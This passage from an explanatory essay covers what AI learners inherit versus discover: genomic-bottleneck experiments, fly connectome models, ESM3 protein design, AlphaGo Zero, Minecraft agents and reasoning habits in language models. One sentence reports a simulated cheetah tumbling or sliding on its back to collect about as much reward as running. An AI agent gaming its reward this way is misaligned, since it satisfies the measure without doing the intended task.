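Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and thinks it may be useful. A small genome has little room for rules that work in only one situation, so evolution may have had to find general ones. He notes that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have quite similar wiring. He also points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so human genomes could have been larger. That is weak evidence, because much of a very large genome is repeated DNA.

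A short rule may take a great deal of work to carry out. One of Zador's examples is to find the network that plays Go best, given the rules of the game. That rule fits on one line, but following it takes an enormous search. So the arithmetic limits how much information a newborn can get from its genes, but it doesn't measure how much work remains for growth and learning.

The human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, far less than the files that hold today's largest language models. Its small size doesn't make it easy to reproduce in a machine, because evolution had to find those particular bits, and they are instructions for living cells. Zador thinks that training an artificial network plays the role of both evolution and learning. Karpathy similarly compares pretraining with evolution.

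### Passing a skill through a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, tested whether a small set of wiring rules can encode a skill. They used one network to do a task and a much smaller "genome" network to generate its connections. Every neuron in the task network has a label made of zeros and ones. The genome network takes the labels of two neurons and gives the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the whole task network, much as development produces a brain.

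On a handwritten digit recognition task, the team repeated a training cycle 500 times. In each cycle, they trained the working network on 10,000 images, then trained the genome network to reproduce the improved connections. The genome network was too small to do this exactly, so it produced an approximation, which became the starting point for the next cycle. This favoured connections that were useful for the task and followed simple rules.

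The working network for digits had 636,010 adjustable numbers, while one of the genome networks had 1,973. The table shows how well newly generated networks did before any training of their own. Guessing would score 10%.

| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
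| Photographs of ten kinds of object | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

When the team shuffled the generated connection strengths in the digit network, its score fell to chance. So the genome network had encoded where the strong and weak connections belonged, not just how many of each to include.

On the photographs, the generated networks followed the same learning curve as a network that started from nothing but began further along it, so the inherited skill did not make learning faster.

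Whether the inheritance helped with a new task depended on the task and on the part inherited. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a random network did. A network generated for the photographs learned to read house numbers as quickly as a full copy of the original, though its genome held 92 times fewer numbers. When the team passed on only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% correct after 3.2 passes through the training images, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Passing on only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from nothing, probably because those layers were too specialised for the old task.

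The method also worked on reinforcement learning. In the video game BeamRider, compression by a factor of about 3,500 preserved nearly all of the skill. After ordinary training, a simulated cheetah often tumbled on its head or slid along on its back, which could earn about as much reward as running. With a genome 4.9 times smaller than the working network, it ran normally. When the team increased gravity by half, the compressed version did badly at first but adapted much faster than an uncompressed copy.

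These compressions are far smaller than the 600,000-fold compression in Zador's argument, and the tasks are much simpler than an animal's life. The method needed gradient training to find each skill, and it passed what the working network learned back into its genome, which animals can't do, as Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment is good evidence that a small genome can pass on a skill, but the skill still has to be found first.

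### New abilities built on old circuits

If evolution works by changing the rules for building a brain, newer abilities should rely largely on modified versions of older circuits. *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (Cisek, 2019) proposes that neuroscientists build their theories in the order that brains evolved, starting with the simplest ancestral brain and adding each change where it occurred.

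Cisek (2022), in *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates*, traces how the control of behaviour evolved in the human lineage. Early vertebrates had a midbrain region, the tectum, with one circuit for turning towards prey and another for fleeing from threats. Lampreys, fish, amphibians, birds and mammals still have these circuits. In his account, later brains added more ways to choose and guide actions. Early mammals found food by running around and sniffing. Primates in trees could avoid dangerous journeys by looking at fruit from a distance, so the circuits that aim the eyes also began to help decide what to reach for. Cisek thinks more deliberate choices may have evolved from this.

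Bennett (2021), in *Five Breakthroughs*, divides the same history into five stages.

| Stage | Animals | New ability |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Early animals with a left and a right side | Turning towards good things and away from bad ones |
| Reinforcing | Early vertebrates | Learning by trial and error which actions bring reward |
| Simulating | Early mammals | Trying out actions in imagination |
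| Mentalizing | Early primates | Modelling what oneself and others want and know |
| Speaking | Early humans | Language and music |

Bennett argues that each stage was "only possible" because of the one before, and compares this to television's dependence on electricity. Electricity is a component of television, but gas lighting, which many homes had before either, was only a predecessor.

Anatomy provides better evidence than the order of events. Bennett thinks mammals use the hippocampus to imagine routes, and that it evolved from a region that already held maps of space in early vertebrates. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) came close to a removal test in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, where they asked five people with damage to the hippocampus to imagine scenes such as lying on a tropical beach. Four of the five had trouble putting together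 a coherent scene, which suggests that the old mapping system is part of human imagination.

It doesn't show that everything that plans needs this component. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, worked out the consequences of possible moves without first learning to play by trial and error. It could not see or move. Its programmers had supplied the rules, so it didn't need to discover how the pieces move. In Bennett's terms, it could simulate in a narrow way but could not reinforce or steer.

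The case for the last stage, language, is weaker. Bennett argues that language depends on mentalizing, partly because the two use overlapping brain regions, but two abilities can share a region without one depending on the other. He calls his model a first approximation and stresses that other lineages often evolved similar abilities separately. Cisek says his own sequence is "likely to be mistaken in some important details".

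Zador drew a practical conclusion much like Brooks's. He suggested that AI researchers should aim for the intelligence of a mouse, because the step from there to human intelligence might be small. Comparative neuroscience gives good reason to think that human abilities contain older components, but it can't show that engineers have to build those components in the order they evolved.

### Copying the wiring of a fly

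A copy of a finished brain would include even the components nobody had identified. Researchers can now cut a fruit fly's brain into very thin layers, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace the connections between neurons. The resulting map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect and how many contacts they share, but not how each neuron responds to its inputs.

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The wiring map supplied the connections, and earlier measurements of gene activity indicated whether each one excites or inhibits. The researchers still had to find 734 numbers, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds,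 but without the map they would have had to find more than a million.

They found the numbers by training the model to detect motion in video, without recordings from real neurons. They then compared its activity with the results of 26 earlier studies. The ten best of 50 trained models, taken together, correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to light getting brighter or dimmer. These models also identified the two families of neurons that biologists already knew to detect the direction of motion.

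The predictions needed both the map and the training. With the right map but random values for the 734 numbers, the model still predicted responses to bright and dim light but did poorly on direction. Training without the detailed map also gave poor predictions.

Even the map and the training together did not fully determine how the circuit works. One type of neuron that responds to upward motion in real flies responded to downward motion in some of the trained models, and those models detected motion almost as well.

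Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled the fruit fly's whole central brain, more than 125,000 neurons, without training the model. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The team took most of the settings from earlier studies, used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, and left only one parameter free, the strength of a single contact between neurons.

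When the researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, the signal reached a motor neuron that lifts the fly's mouthparts. This happened in every run, but in only 1 run out of 100 after they shuffled the connection strengths. The model also predicted that a poorly understood group of taste neurons, which earlier work had linked to attraction, would discourage feeding. The researchers activated those neurons in real flies, and this did discourage feeding.

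Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% agreed with experiments. That figure is a little inflated because it includes tests of whether each of 106 cell types affected the mouthparts. Only 14 did, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right 87% of the time. The model did much better than that, identifying 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm. Without those 106 tests, the overall agreement is 84%.

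Some of the errors have a clear cause. Model neurons are silent until something activates them, so activating a neuron that quiets a constantly active neighbour in the animal has no effect in the model. The model also leaves out hunger, direct electrical connections between neurons, and signalling chemicals that spread beyond the point of contact.

In both cases, the researchers tested circuits whose purpose biologists already understood. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) tried to infer an unknown purpose from the wiring, and predicted that six types of neuron help flies see shapes. That prediction still needed experimental tests.

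### From brain maps to moving bodies

Later work has added bodies to these models. *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed simulated fly that can walk and fly. Its controller is an artificial neural network trained by reinforcement learning to imitate recordings of real flies, rather than a copy of a fly's brain.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, the company where Shiu now works, announced that it had connected his team's brain model to a simulated body that could walk to food, groom itself and feed. According to the company, signals from a few of the model's output neurons selected the movements, while separate controllers moved the legs. The system is therefore an impressive combination of parts, but it isn't evidence that the brain map alone is enough to make a fly walk.

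Larger wiring maps are also becoming available. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) describes a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with some 200,000 cells and 500 million connections, and recordings of the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same tissue. Such recordings could help supply information that a wiring map leaves out.

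### Why the worm's wiring was not enough

Biologists have had a nearly complete map of the *C. elegans* nervous system since 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, but researchers have not been able to predict how its nervous system behaves from the wiring alone.

Lappalainen and colleagues tried to predict the activity of artificial networks from a map of their connections alone, to find out when such a map should be enough. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85 when only 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. Adding rough estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 in both cases.

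By that standard the worm should be easy, since at most about 8% of its possible connections exist, but it also has signals that travel outside its wiring, which the artificial networks did not. Shiu and colleagues cite recent recordings in which the wiring did not predict well how activity spread through the worm's nervous system. They attribute this to chemicals that travel between neurons that are not directly connected. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* notes that researchers have also fitted models of the whole worm brain to recordings of its activity, using the anatomy as a constraint.

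### Proteins, where evolution left a better record

Engineers can use a large record of evolution's successes to design proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, so biologists can write it as a string of letters, and they have collected billions of these strings. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, trained a model called ESM3 on 2.78 billion natural proteins. It learned by filling in hidden parts of their sequences, structures and descriptions, much as a language model learns to predict missing words.

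The team used ESM3 to design a new green fluorescent protein, which biologists use to make cells glow. They gave the model a few essential amino acids and part of the structure of a known protein, generated tens of thousands of designs, and made and tested 88 of them. One was very different from any known fluorescent protein and still glowed, though about 50 times more faintly than natural ones. Starting from that design, they generated and tested another batch of candidates and found one about as bright as the natural proteins. This protein matched its closest known relative at only 58% of amino acid positions.

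Hayes and colleagues estimate that evolution would take about 500 million years to produce a protein that different. That figure measures how different the proteins are, not how many trials the model saved. Even so, the team tested fewer than 200 candidates, which is remarkable because most random changes on that scale would destroy the protein's ability to glow. ESM3 learned only from evolution's successful proteins, with no record of the failures. But the search still needed laboratory tests and an intermediate step, since the team used the faint protein to find the bright one.

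Animal behaviour has no record comparable to protein sequences. A protein's sequence largely determines the finished protein, but a film of a running zebra doesn't show how the animal controls its movements. Extinct animals left bones and footprints but very little evidence of how they made decisions. Genomes hold the rules behind innate behaviour, but biologists have matched only a tiny part of that DNA to particular behaviours.

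Humans are the exception, because people have recorded so much of their own behaviour, especially in writing.

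## Agents trained with and without human examples

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts, and observes the result. Researchers can measure how much human examples help by training the same kind of agent twice. One copy starts with random settings and learns only by reinforcement learning. The other learns from human examples before going through the same reinforcement learning. If everything else is the same, any difference in skill or resources used comes from the examples.

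Agents trained with and without human examples often differ in other ways too. Even when an agent starts "from scratch", people have designed its network, chosen its controls and decided what earns a reward. If such an agent fails, the result is also hard to interpret, because it shows only that one method failed with a given amount of training.

### Go with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to defeat a world champion at Go.

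AlphaGo had two neural networks. One learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning. The other learned to predict who would win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo explored possible continuations, using the first network to pick promising moves and the second to evaluate the resulting positions. One version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A stronger one beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

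Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that never saw a human game and learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. A single network both suggested moves and predicted the winner, and the program explored 1,600 continuations for every move. The move chosen after this search was usually much stronger than the network's first guess, so the network could be trained to match the search's choices.

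For each position, the network gives a probability *p* for every move and a predicted result *v*. The search then gives its own probabilities *π*, and the game eventually ends with a result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*,

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large. The first part is large when the network predicted the wrong winner. The second is large when it gave a low probability to moves that the search preferred. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network something better to learn from, and the cycle repeats.

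After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained over several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. The table gives the ratings from a tournament between the programs, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

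| Program | Learned from human games first | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | no | 5,185 |

### Did the human games hold AlphaGo back?

In *AlphaGo Zero*, a summary for DeepMind's website, Silver and Hassabis (2017) say the program is strong because the limits of human knowledge no longer constrain it. Its rating, 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee's, seems to support this, but AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, which could account for most of that lead. When Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games, the newer type of network added over 600 points, and combining the two networks into one added about 600 more. These gains may not carry over exactly to AlphaGo Zero.

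In a second experiment, the team trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network to predict moves in recorded human games. This copy was the better player at first, and it remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player could beat it within 24 hours, so the human games gave a head start of about a day. However, the copy had no chance to improve by playing, so the experiment compares imitation with search and doesn't test imitation followed by search.

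AlphaGo Master comes closest to that missing case. It used the same kind of network and the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11, which is good evidence that a program can reach the highest level without human games. The result is weaker evidence that human games do harm, because Master also relied on hand-written descriptions of the position and on fast simulated games to judge it, and either could explain its loss.

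AlphaGo Zero did without human examples, but it needed a great many trials. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000 games, and AlphaGo Zero played 27 times as many in three days. If those games averaged 200 moves, it explored about 1.6 trillion continuations. At 0.4 seconds a move, playing the games one after another would have taken about 12 years, so some 1,500 games must have been running at any moment. (The four specialised chips that DeepMind often mentions are what the finished program used to play a match, not what it took to train it.)

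### Why Go can be learned from nothing

AlphaGo Zero had an exact copy of the rules, so it could work out the position after any sequence of moves without error and score any finished game. This allowed it to look ahead, which added more than 2,100 points to its rating. The network alone, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, was rated only 3,055. As in Zador's Go example, the rules were sufficient in principle, given enough computing.

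AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was. The only reward came at the end of the game, and a beginner who plays only champions loses every time, without learning which moves were better. When two beginners play each other, one of them wins. As the program improved, so did its opponent, and the games became harder without anyone having to design a curriculum. To keep the standard rising, DeepMind tested each new version in 400 games against the best so far and replaced the best only if the new version won more than 55% of them.

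The program could also restart from an empty board any number of times, and every game ended within 722 moves. DeepMind supplied a few smaller pieces of knowledge, such as the fact that rotating the board doesn't change the game.

Few tasks outside board games have both exact rules and a simple way to score the result. A kitchen robot has no exact rules for what happens when it drops an egg, and an engineer who wants a machine to write a good history book can't score the book by counting.

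AlphaGo Zero still went through something like a beginner's stage. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones, as new players do, and after 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory. It also rediscovered many standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to favour variations that nobody had known. But it learned ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board, only much later in training, although they are among the first things people learn. Go can therefore be mastered without learning ladders early.

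### Learning Minecraft from videos

Minecraft has no opponent of equal strength. The player explores a world of blocks that is different in every game and collects materials to make tools. To get a diamond, she has to chop wood, turn it into planks and sticks, and build a crafting table. She then makes a wooden pickaxe and uses it to mine stone for a better pickaxe and a furnace. Next she has to mine iron ore, smelt it, make an iron pickaxe and find a diamond deep underground. The rules enforce this order in every game, whoever is playing.

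*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an agent could learn to play Minecraft with and without human examples. Players have posted many Minecraft videos online, but the videos don't show which keys they pressed. The team at OpenAI therefore paid people to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to work out the player's action at each moment from the video frames before and after it. This is much easier than deciding what to do next, because the network can see what happened afterwards. It identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy, and later tests suggested that about 100 hours of recorded play would have been enough.

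The team then used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained another network to imitate the players in it. This second network could chop trees, swim, hunt animals and occasionally make a crafting table. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the paid players made 5.44.

For the main comparison, the agents had ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, which requires three diamonds and usually takes a skilled human more than twenty minutes. They controlled the game as a person does, with a mouse and keyboard, at 20 actions per second. The team rewarded 15 kinds of item along the way. Each kind of wooden or stone item was worth up to one point in total, each kind involving coal up to two, and each kind involving iron up to four. Each diamond earned 8/3 of a point and each diamond pickaxe eight points, with no limit on either.

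| Starting point | What reinforcement learning achieved |
|---|---|
| Random settings | Almost no reward, and no reliable way of collecting wood |
| Imitation of all the videos | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| The same, then extra imitation of the early game | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

Human players given the same goal and ten minutes obtained the three items in the last row in 57%, 15% and 12% of games.

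The agent with random settings failed at the first step, despite the intermediate rewards, because it never got any wood and so never received the reward for it. An agent already facing a tree has to hold down the attack button for 60 steps in a row to get a log. If it presses the button at random half the time, its chance of doing so is one in 2⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸.

In the third row, extra practice at the beginning of the game improved the agent's results at the end. The agent practised by imitating videos with titles such as "let's play episode 1". Before any reinforcement learning, it made about 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the agent without this practice, so it would have reached the later stages more often and had more chances to learn from them.

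The intermediate rewards could also mislead. Once a player has made a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to get the reward for stone is to dig straight down. But she then leaves behind the crafting table she needs to make the stone pickaxe.

### Keeping what the agent has inherited

An agent can lose inherited skills before it needs them. The imitating network was trained on videos of players smelting iron, so it may have learned something about how to do it. But reinforcement learning started with wood, and while the agent got better at chopping trees, nothing rewarded it for keeping any ability to use a furnace.

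Baker and colleagues dealt with this by adding a penalty for behaving differently from the original imitating network, then slowly reducing it. Without the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 games, and the agent made only the four items it could make at the start: logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Lessin and colleagues had solved a similar problem by locking each skill of their virtual creatures after it evolved.

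So the videos gave the agent a starting position and also showed it which actions were worth trying when it had no reward to go on. That is why the team guided exploration with the imitating network instead of random key presses.

### Diamonds without human examples

A few months later, DreamerV3 collected diamonds without watching anyone play. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the first program to do this from scratch. As DreamerV3 plays, it trains a "world model", a network that predicts what the program will see and what reward it will get after each possible action. DreamerV3 then practises in short sequences predicted by the model, so it can learn a good deal from each step in the real game.

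All ten copies that the team trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. By the end of training, they found diamonds in 0.4% of games.

| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human play to learn from | about 70,000 hours | none |
| Controls | mouse and keyboard | simplified commands |
| Length of a game | 10 minutes | up to 30 minutes |
| Items rewarded | 15, with more for later ones | 12, one point each |
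| Steps of trial and error | 16.8 billion | 100 million |
| Games in which it found a diamond | almost 20% | 0.4% |

At 20 steps per second, 16.8 billion steps is about 27 years of play, and 100 million is about 58 days. DreamerV3 trained for nine days on one graphics processor. Hafner and colleagues compare this with 720 graphics processors for nine days for Video PreTraining, but Baker and colleagues give that figure for training their largest imitating network. Their reinforcement learning started from a smaller network and took about six days on 80 graphics processors and 56,719 CPUs. The difference in computation is still very large, but it doesn't measure how much human examples add or save, because the two agents played under different conditions.

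The controls probably mattered most. DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single command instead of using a mouse to drag materials around a menu, and its designers had made it easier to keep hitting a block. It also received a list of everything it was carrying. Under these conditions, even PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, collected about five of the 12 rewarded items when trained from scratch. The agent that failed to collect wood in the OpenAI experiment used a close relative of PPO. It therefore seems likely that much of what agents learned from the videos was how to operate the mouse and keyboard, and that simplified controls reduced the need to learn this.

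DreamerV3 was also given the list of 12 items. Somebody who knew the game had worked out the stages from wood to planks and eventually to diamonds, and had assigned a point to each. PPO and the two other methods in the comparison had the same reward scheme, and none of them found a diamond, so the world model clearly helped. The comparison doesn't show how DreamerV3 would do with a reward for diamonds alone.

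### Practising inside a recording

Its successor, Dreamer 4, combines human records with search. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it the task of learning to get diamonds from recorded human play alone, without practising in the real game. It used the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, and getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 actions.

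Dreamer 4 first learns to predict what happens next in the videos. Most of the videos need no record of the player's actions, because a small amount of labelled play is enough for it to learn what the keys do. It then learns to imitate the players and to predict when they would earn a reward. Finally, it practises by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions, which lets it improve on the play in the recordings. According to the paper, it is the first agent to get diamonds after learning only from recordings, and it did substantially better than a version of Video PreTraining with the same restriction, while using 100 times less data.

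Recordings can therefore save trials in two ways. An agent can copy what people did, and it can also learn how the world responds and then try things that nobody did. The second use may be more useful for a robot, because a bad trial can break something. But the agent's predictions are likely to be poor in situations that the recordings rarely show because players avoided them.

In all these experiments, the agents still had to chop wood before they could mine stone. The human records replaced the search for how to do each of these things. Minecraft is therefore a good test of whether examples shorten a long search, but a poor test of whether an agent can skip a stage, since the rules of the game don't allow it.

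### Four habits in language models

Through pretraining on text, language models inherit far more from people than a Minecraft agent does. Yet two models of about the same size can respond very differently to the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*.

Two language models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, were trained to play Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. For the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models did badly at first. After 250 rounds of identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

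Gandhi and colleagues compared how often the two models did four things that people do when they solve problems:

- checking a result before relying on it
- backtracking, or giving up on an approach that isn't working
- setting a subgoal on the way to the answer
- working backwards from the target

Qwen did all four more often than Llama, even before the reinforcement learning.

That alone could be a coincidence, so the team taught Llama the habits before repeating the reinforcement learning. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote solutions to Countdown puzzles that showed particular combinations of the habits, and the team briefly trained Llama to imitate them. When the examples included backtracking, Llama then improved at least as much as Qwen had. The team also tried examples with no reasoning, and others with meaningless filler as long as the real reasoning. After these, Llama stayed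 at about 30 to 35%, so giving the model more room to write wasn't enough.

The team also collected solutions that showed the habits but failed to reach the target. Llama learned just as well after imitating these as after imitating correct ones. It needed examples of how to search for an answer, and failed attempts could provide them.

The wrong solutions were as useful for training as the correct ones, which goes against the usual idea of reusing only what worked. Imitating them probably helped only because reinforcement learning came afterwards and corrected the model by rewarding correct answers.

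### Are the habits necessary?

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a model must already have some of these habits for this kind of learning to work, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what already appears in successful attempts. For example, a model that never backtracks can't be rewarded for backtracking.

The habits look like stepping stones for this search method, and backtracking and checking are also components of the finished skill. Subgoals and working backwards were less important. When Llama started with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking but reduced the use of the other two. Qwen also partly stopped using one of its habits. Earlier in training it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures. As with the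 digital organisms that evolved EQU, the finished system may no longer show the skills that led to it.

"Necessary" is still too strong a word for what the experiment shows, because it covers only two small models, one game and 250 rounds of training. A longer run, or a method that rewards unusual attempts, might produce backtracking in a model that starts with very little of it.

The team also tested whether a model could learn the habits from ordinary pretraining. They sorted web pages about mathematics into those that showed the habits and those that hardly did. A larger Qwen model rewrote both groups in the same format of question, thoughts and answer, and the team continued Llama's pretraining on one group or the other. Each group contained 8.3 million tokens (words or parts of words), a tiny amount for pretraining. After reinforcement learning, the Llama trained on text showing checking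 and backtracking did about as well as Qwen, while the other improved only a little.

This is a much better test of inheritance than comparing Qwen with Llama, because the two versions of Llama differed only in the text they were trained on. But a Qwen model rewrote the pages, so some of Llama's gains may have come from Qwen rather than from the people who wrote the original pages.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

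*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, may only strengthen what a language model already does, without teaching it anything new. Its main finding is that every line of reasoning in the trained models was already present before reinforcement learning.

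The evidence comes from a measure called pass@*k*. The model gets *k* attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving the problem in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that gets a problem right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. So pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves a problem, while pass@256 gives some idea of whether it can solve it at all.

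Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems in one attempt. Reinforcement learning raises its chance on the first to 90%, but the model stops using the approach that sometimes worked on the second, so its chance there falls to zero. Its average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 1% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 50%. The paper describes cases like this, in which the original model could find a correct solution and the trained model could not.

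On this view, nearly all the ability comes from pretraining, and therefore from people. Reinforcement learning makes the model use that ability more reliably, but with somewhat less variety.

The measure can mislead because a model given many attempts can hit on the right answer by luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 23% chance of finding it in 256 tries, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model reasoned its way to it.

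It is also unclear what should count as a new ability. If a problem takes 30 steps and the model gets each step right half the time, its chance of getting all 30 right is about one in a billion, and 256 attempts would almost never include a correct solution. If training on shorter problems raises the chance for each step to 95%, the model will solve the long problem in about 21% of attempts. The two sides of the dispute could describe this same change differently, one saying that training only made existing steps more frequent and the other that the model can now do something it could not do in practice before.

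### A reply that brings in a teacher

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that ordinary reinforcement learning often fails to raise pass@*k* when *k* is large, and proposes a method to address this. The model first attempts problems repeatedly, to identify those at or beyond the limit of what it can solve. A teacher then gives guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning makes the model reliable at what the teacher has shown it. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 with models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families.

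This shows that the original model's limit isn't fixed, but it contradicts the earlier finding less than the paper's title suggests, because the new reasoning came from the teacher. The model inherited more and then searched from a better starting point. The same remedy worked for Llama in Countdown and, with extra videos of the early game, for the Minecraft agent.

The other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can sometimes go much further. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and found strategies that no human had recorded. The Minecraft agent could barely make a crafting table when it only imitated, but with reinforcement learning it learned to make a diamond pickaxe. One plausible reason is that both agents got useful feedback throughout training. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, so its opponent was always the right strength, and the Minecraft agent got a reward for each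 new item. A language model that is rewarded only for a correct final answer has the problem of sparse reward again. If so, the limit comes from how people have set up the training, and better intermediate rewards or a well-chosen sequence of problems should raise it.

### What human examples hide

The people who made the examples first went through many stages of learning. Someone who posts a Minecraft video learned to see, use her hands and work a computer before she started playing, and she has probably died in the game many times off camera. An agent that copies her benefits from all of this at once. The experiment shows that the agent didn't have to repeat her history, but not which parts of that history someone had to go through before there could be an example to copy.

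Written mathematics leaves out even more. Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found that checking and backtracking were rare. People do both when they work on a problem, but they tend to publish only the solution that worked. This may be why a model can be trained on a great deal of mathematics and still not learn these habits.

Comparing an agent that has human examples with one that has none measures the combined effect of everything in the examples. The stepping-stone test needs examples that lack only the skill in question, which is roughly what Gandhi and colleagues made with their two sets of web pages. Even then, a final score doesn't show which stages the agent went through. An agent that learns from expert examples may jump straight to expert behaviour or pass quickly through the same early stages as a beginner, and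 it could get the same score either way.

| Experiment | Inherited from people | Still found by search | What failed without the inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Exact rules and scoring, and the design of the network | How to judge positions and choose moves | Nothing failed for lack of human games |
| Video PreTraining | About 70,000 hours of play, and rewards for 15 items | A reliable route from wood to a diamond pickaxe | Collecting wood |
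| DreamerV3 | Simplified controls, and rewards for 12 items | Everything from chopping wood to finding diamonds | It had no human play to remove, and every method compared with it had the same rewards |
| Dreamer 4 | Recorded play | Better play, by practising inside its own predictions | The task allows no trials in the real game, so it can't start without recordings |
| Llama playing Countdown | Pretraining, plus examples of checking and backtracking | Which habits to use, and how to solve the puzzles | Progress beyond about 30 to 35% |
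| Curriculum reinforcement learning | Pretraining, plus a teacher's guidance on the hardest problems | Reliable use of what the teacher showed | Ordinary training often fails to raise the number of problems solved in many attempts |

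## The order in which learners acquire skills

Researchers can find out which stages a learner goes through by testing its checkpoints, the copies of the network that developers save during training. If some stages are unavoidable, different learners should acquire skills in the same order, and a learner that misses one stage should not reach the next.

A shared order of learning is weak evidence on its own that later skills depend on earlier ones, because the earlier skills may just come up more often. Suppose a baker needs to read 50 recipes of a kind to learn it, and in her library one recipe in ten is for flatbread and one in a thousand is for croissants. She will learn flatbread after about 500 recipes and croissants after about 50,000. Everyone who reads a similar library will learn them in that order, but removing the flatbread recipes would not delay learning croissants. We can distinguish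 real dependence from a difference in frequency only by running an experiment that removes or adds a skill.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learns chess in the same way, without human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in its network as it trained for a million steps.

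The team used a method called probing. They ran a checkpoint on up to 100,000 positions from human games and recorded the 16,384 numbers that make up one layer's activity. They then fitted a simple formula, a weighted sum of a small share of those numbers, to predict a concept such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. If the formula also works on new positions, the layer contains information about the concept in an easily readable form. The team repeated this for each layer, many checkpoints and more than a hundred concepts. As a control, they fitted the same kind of formula to the raw board to see what the network's calculations had added.

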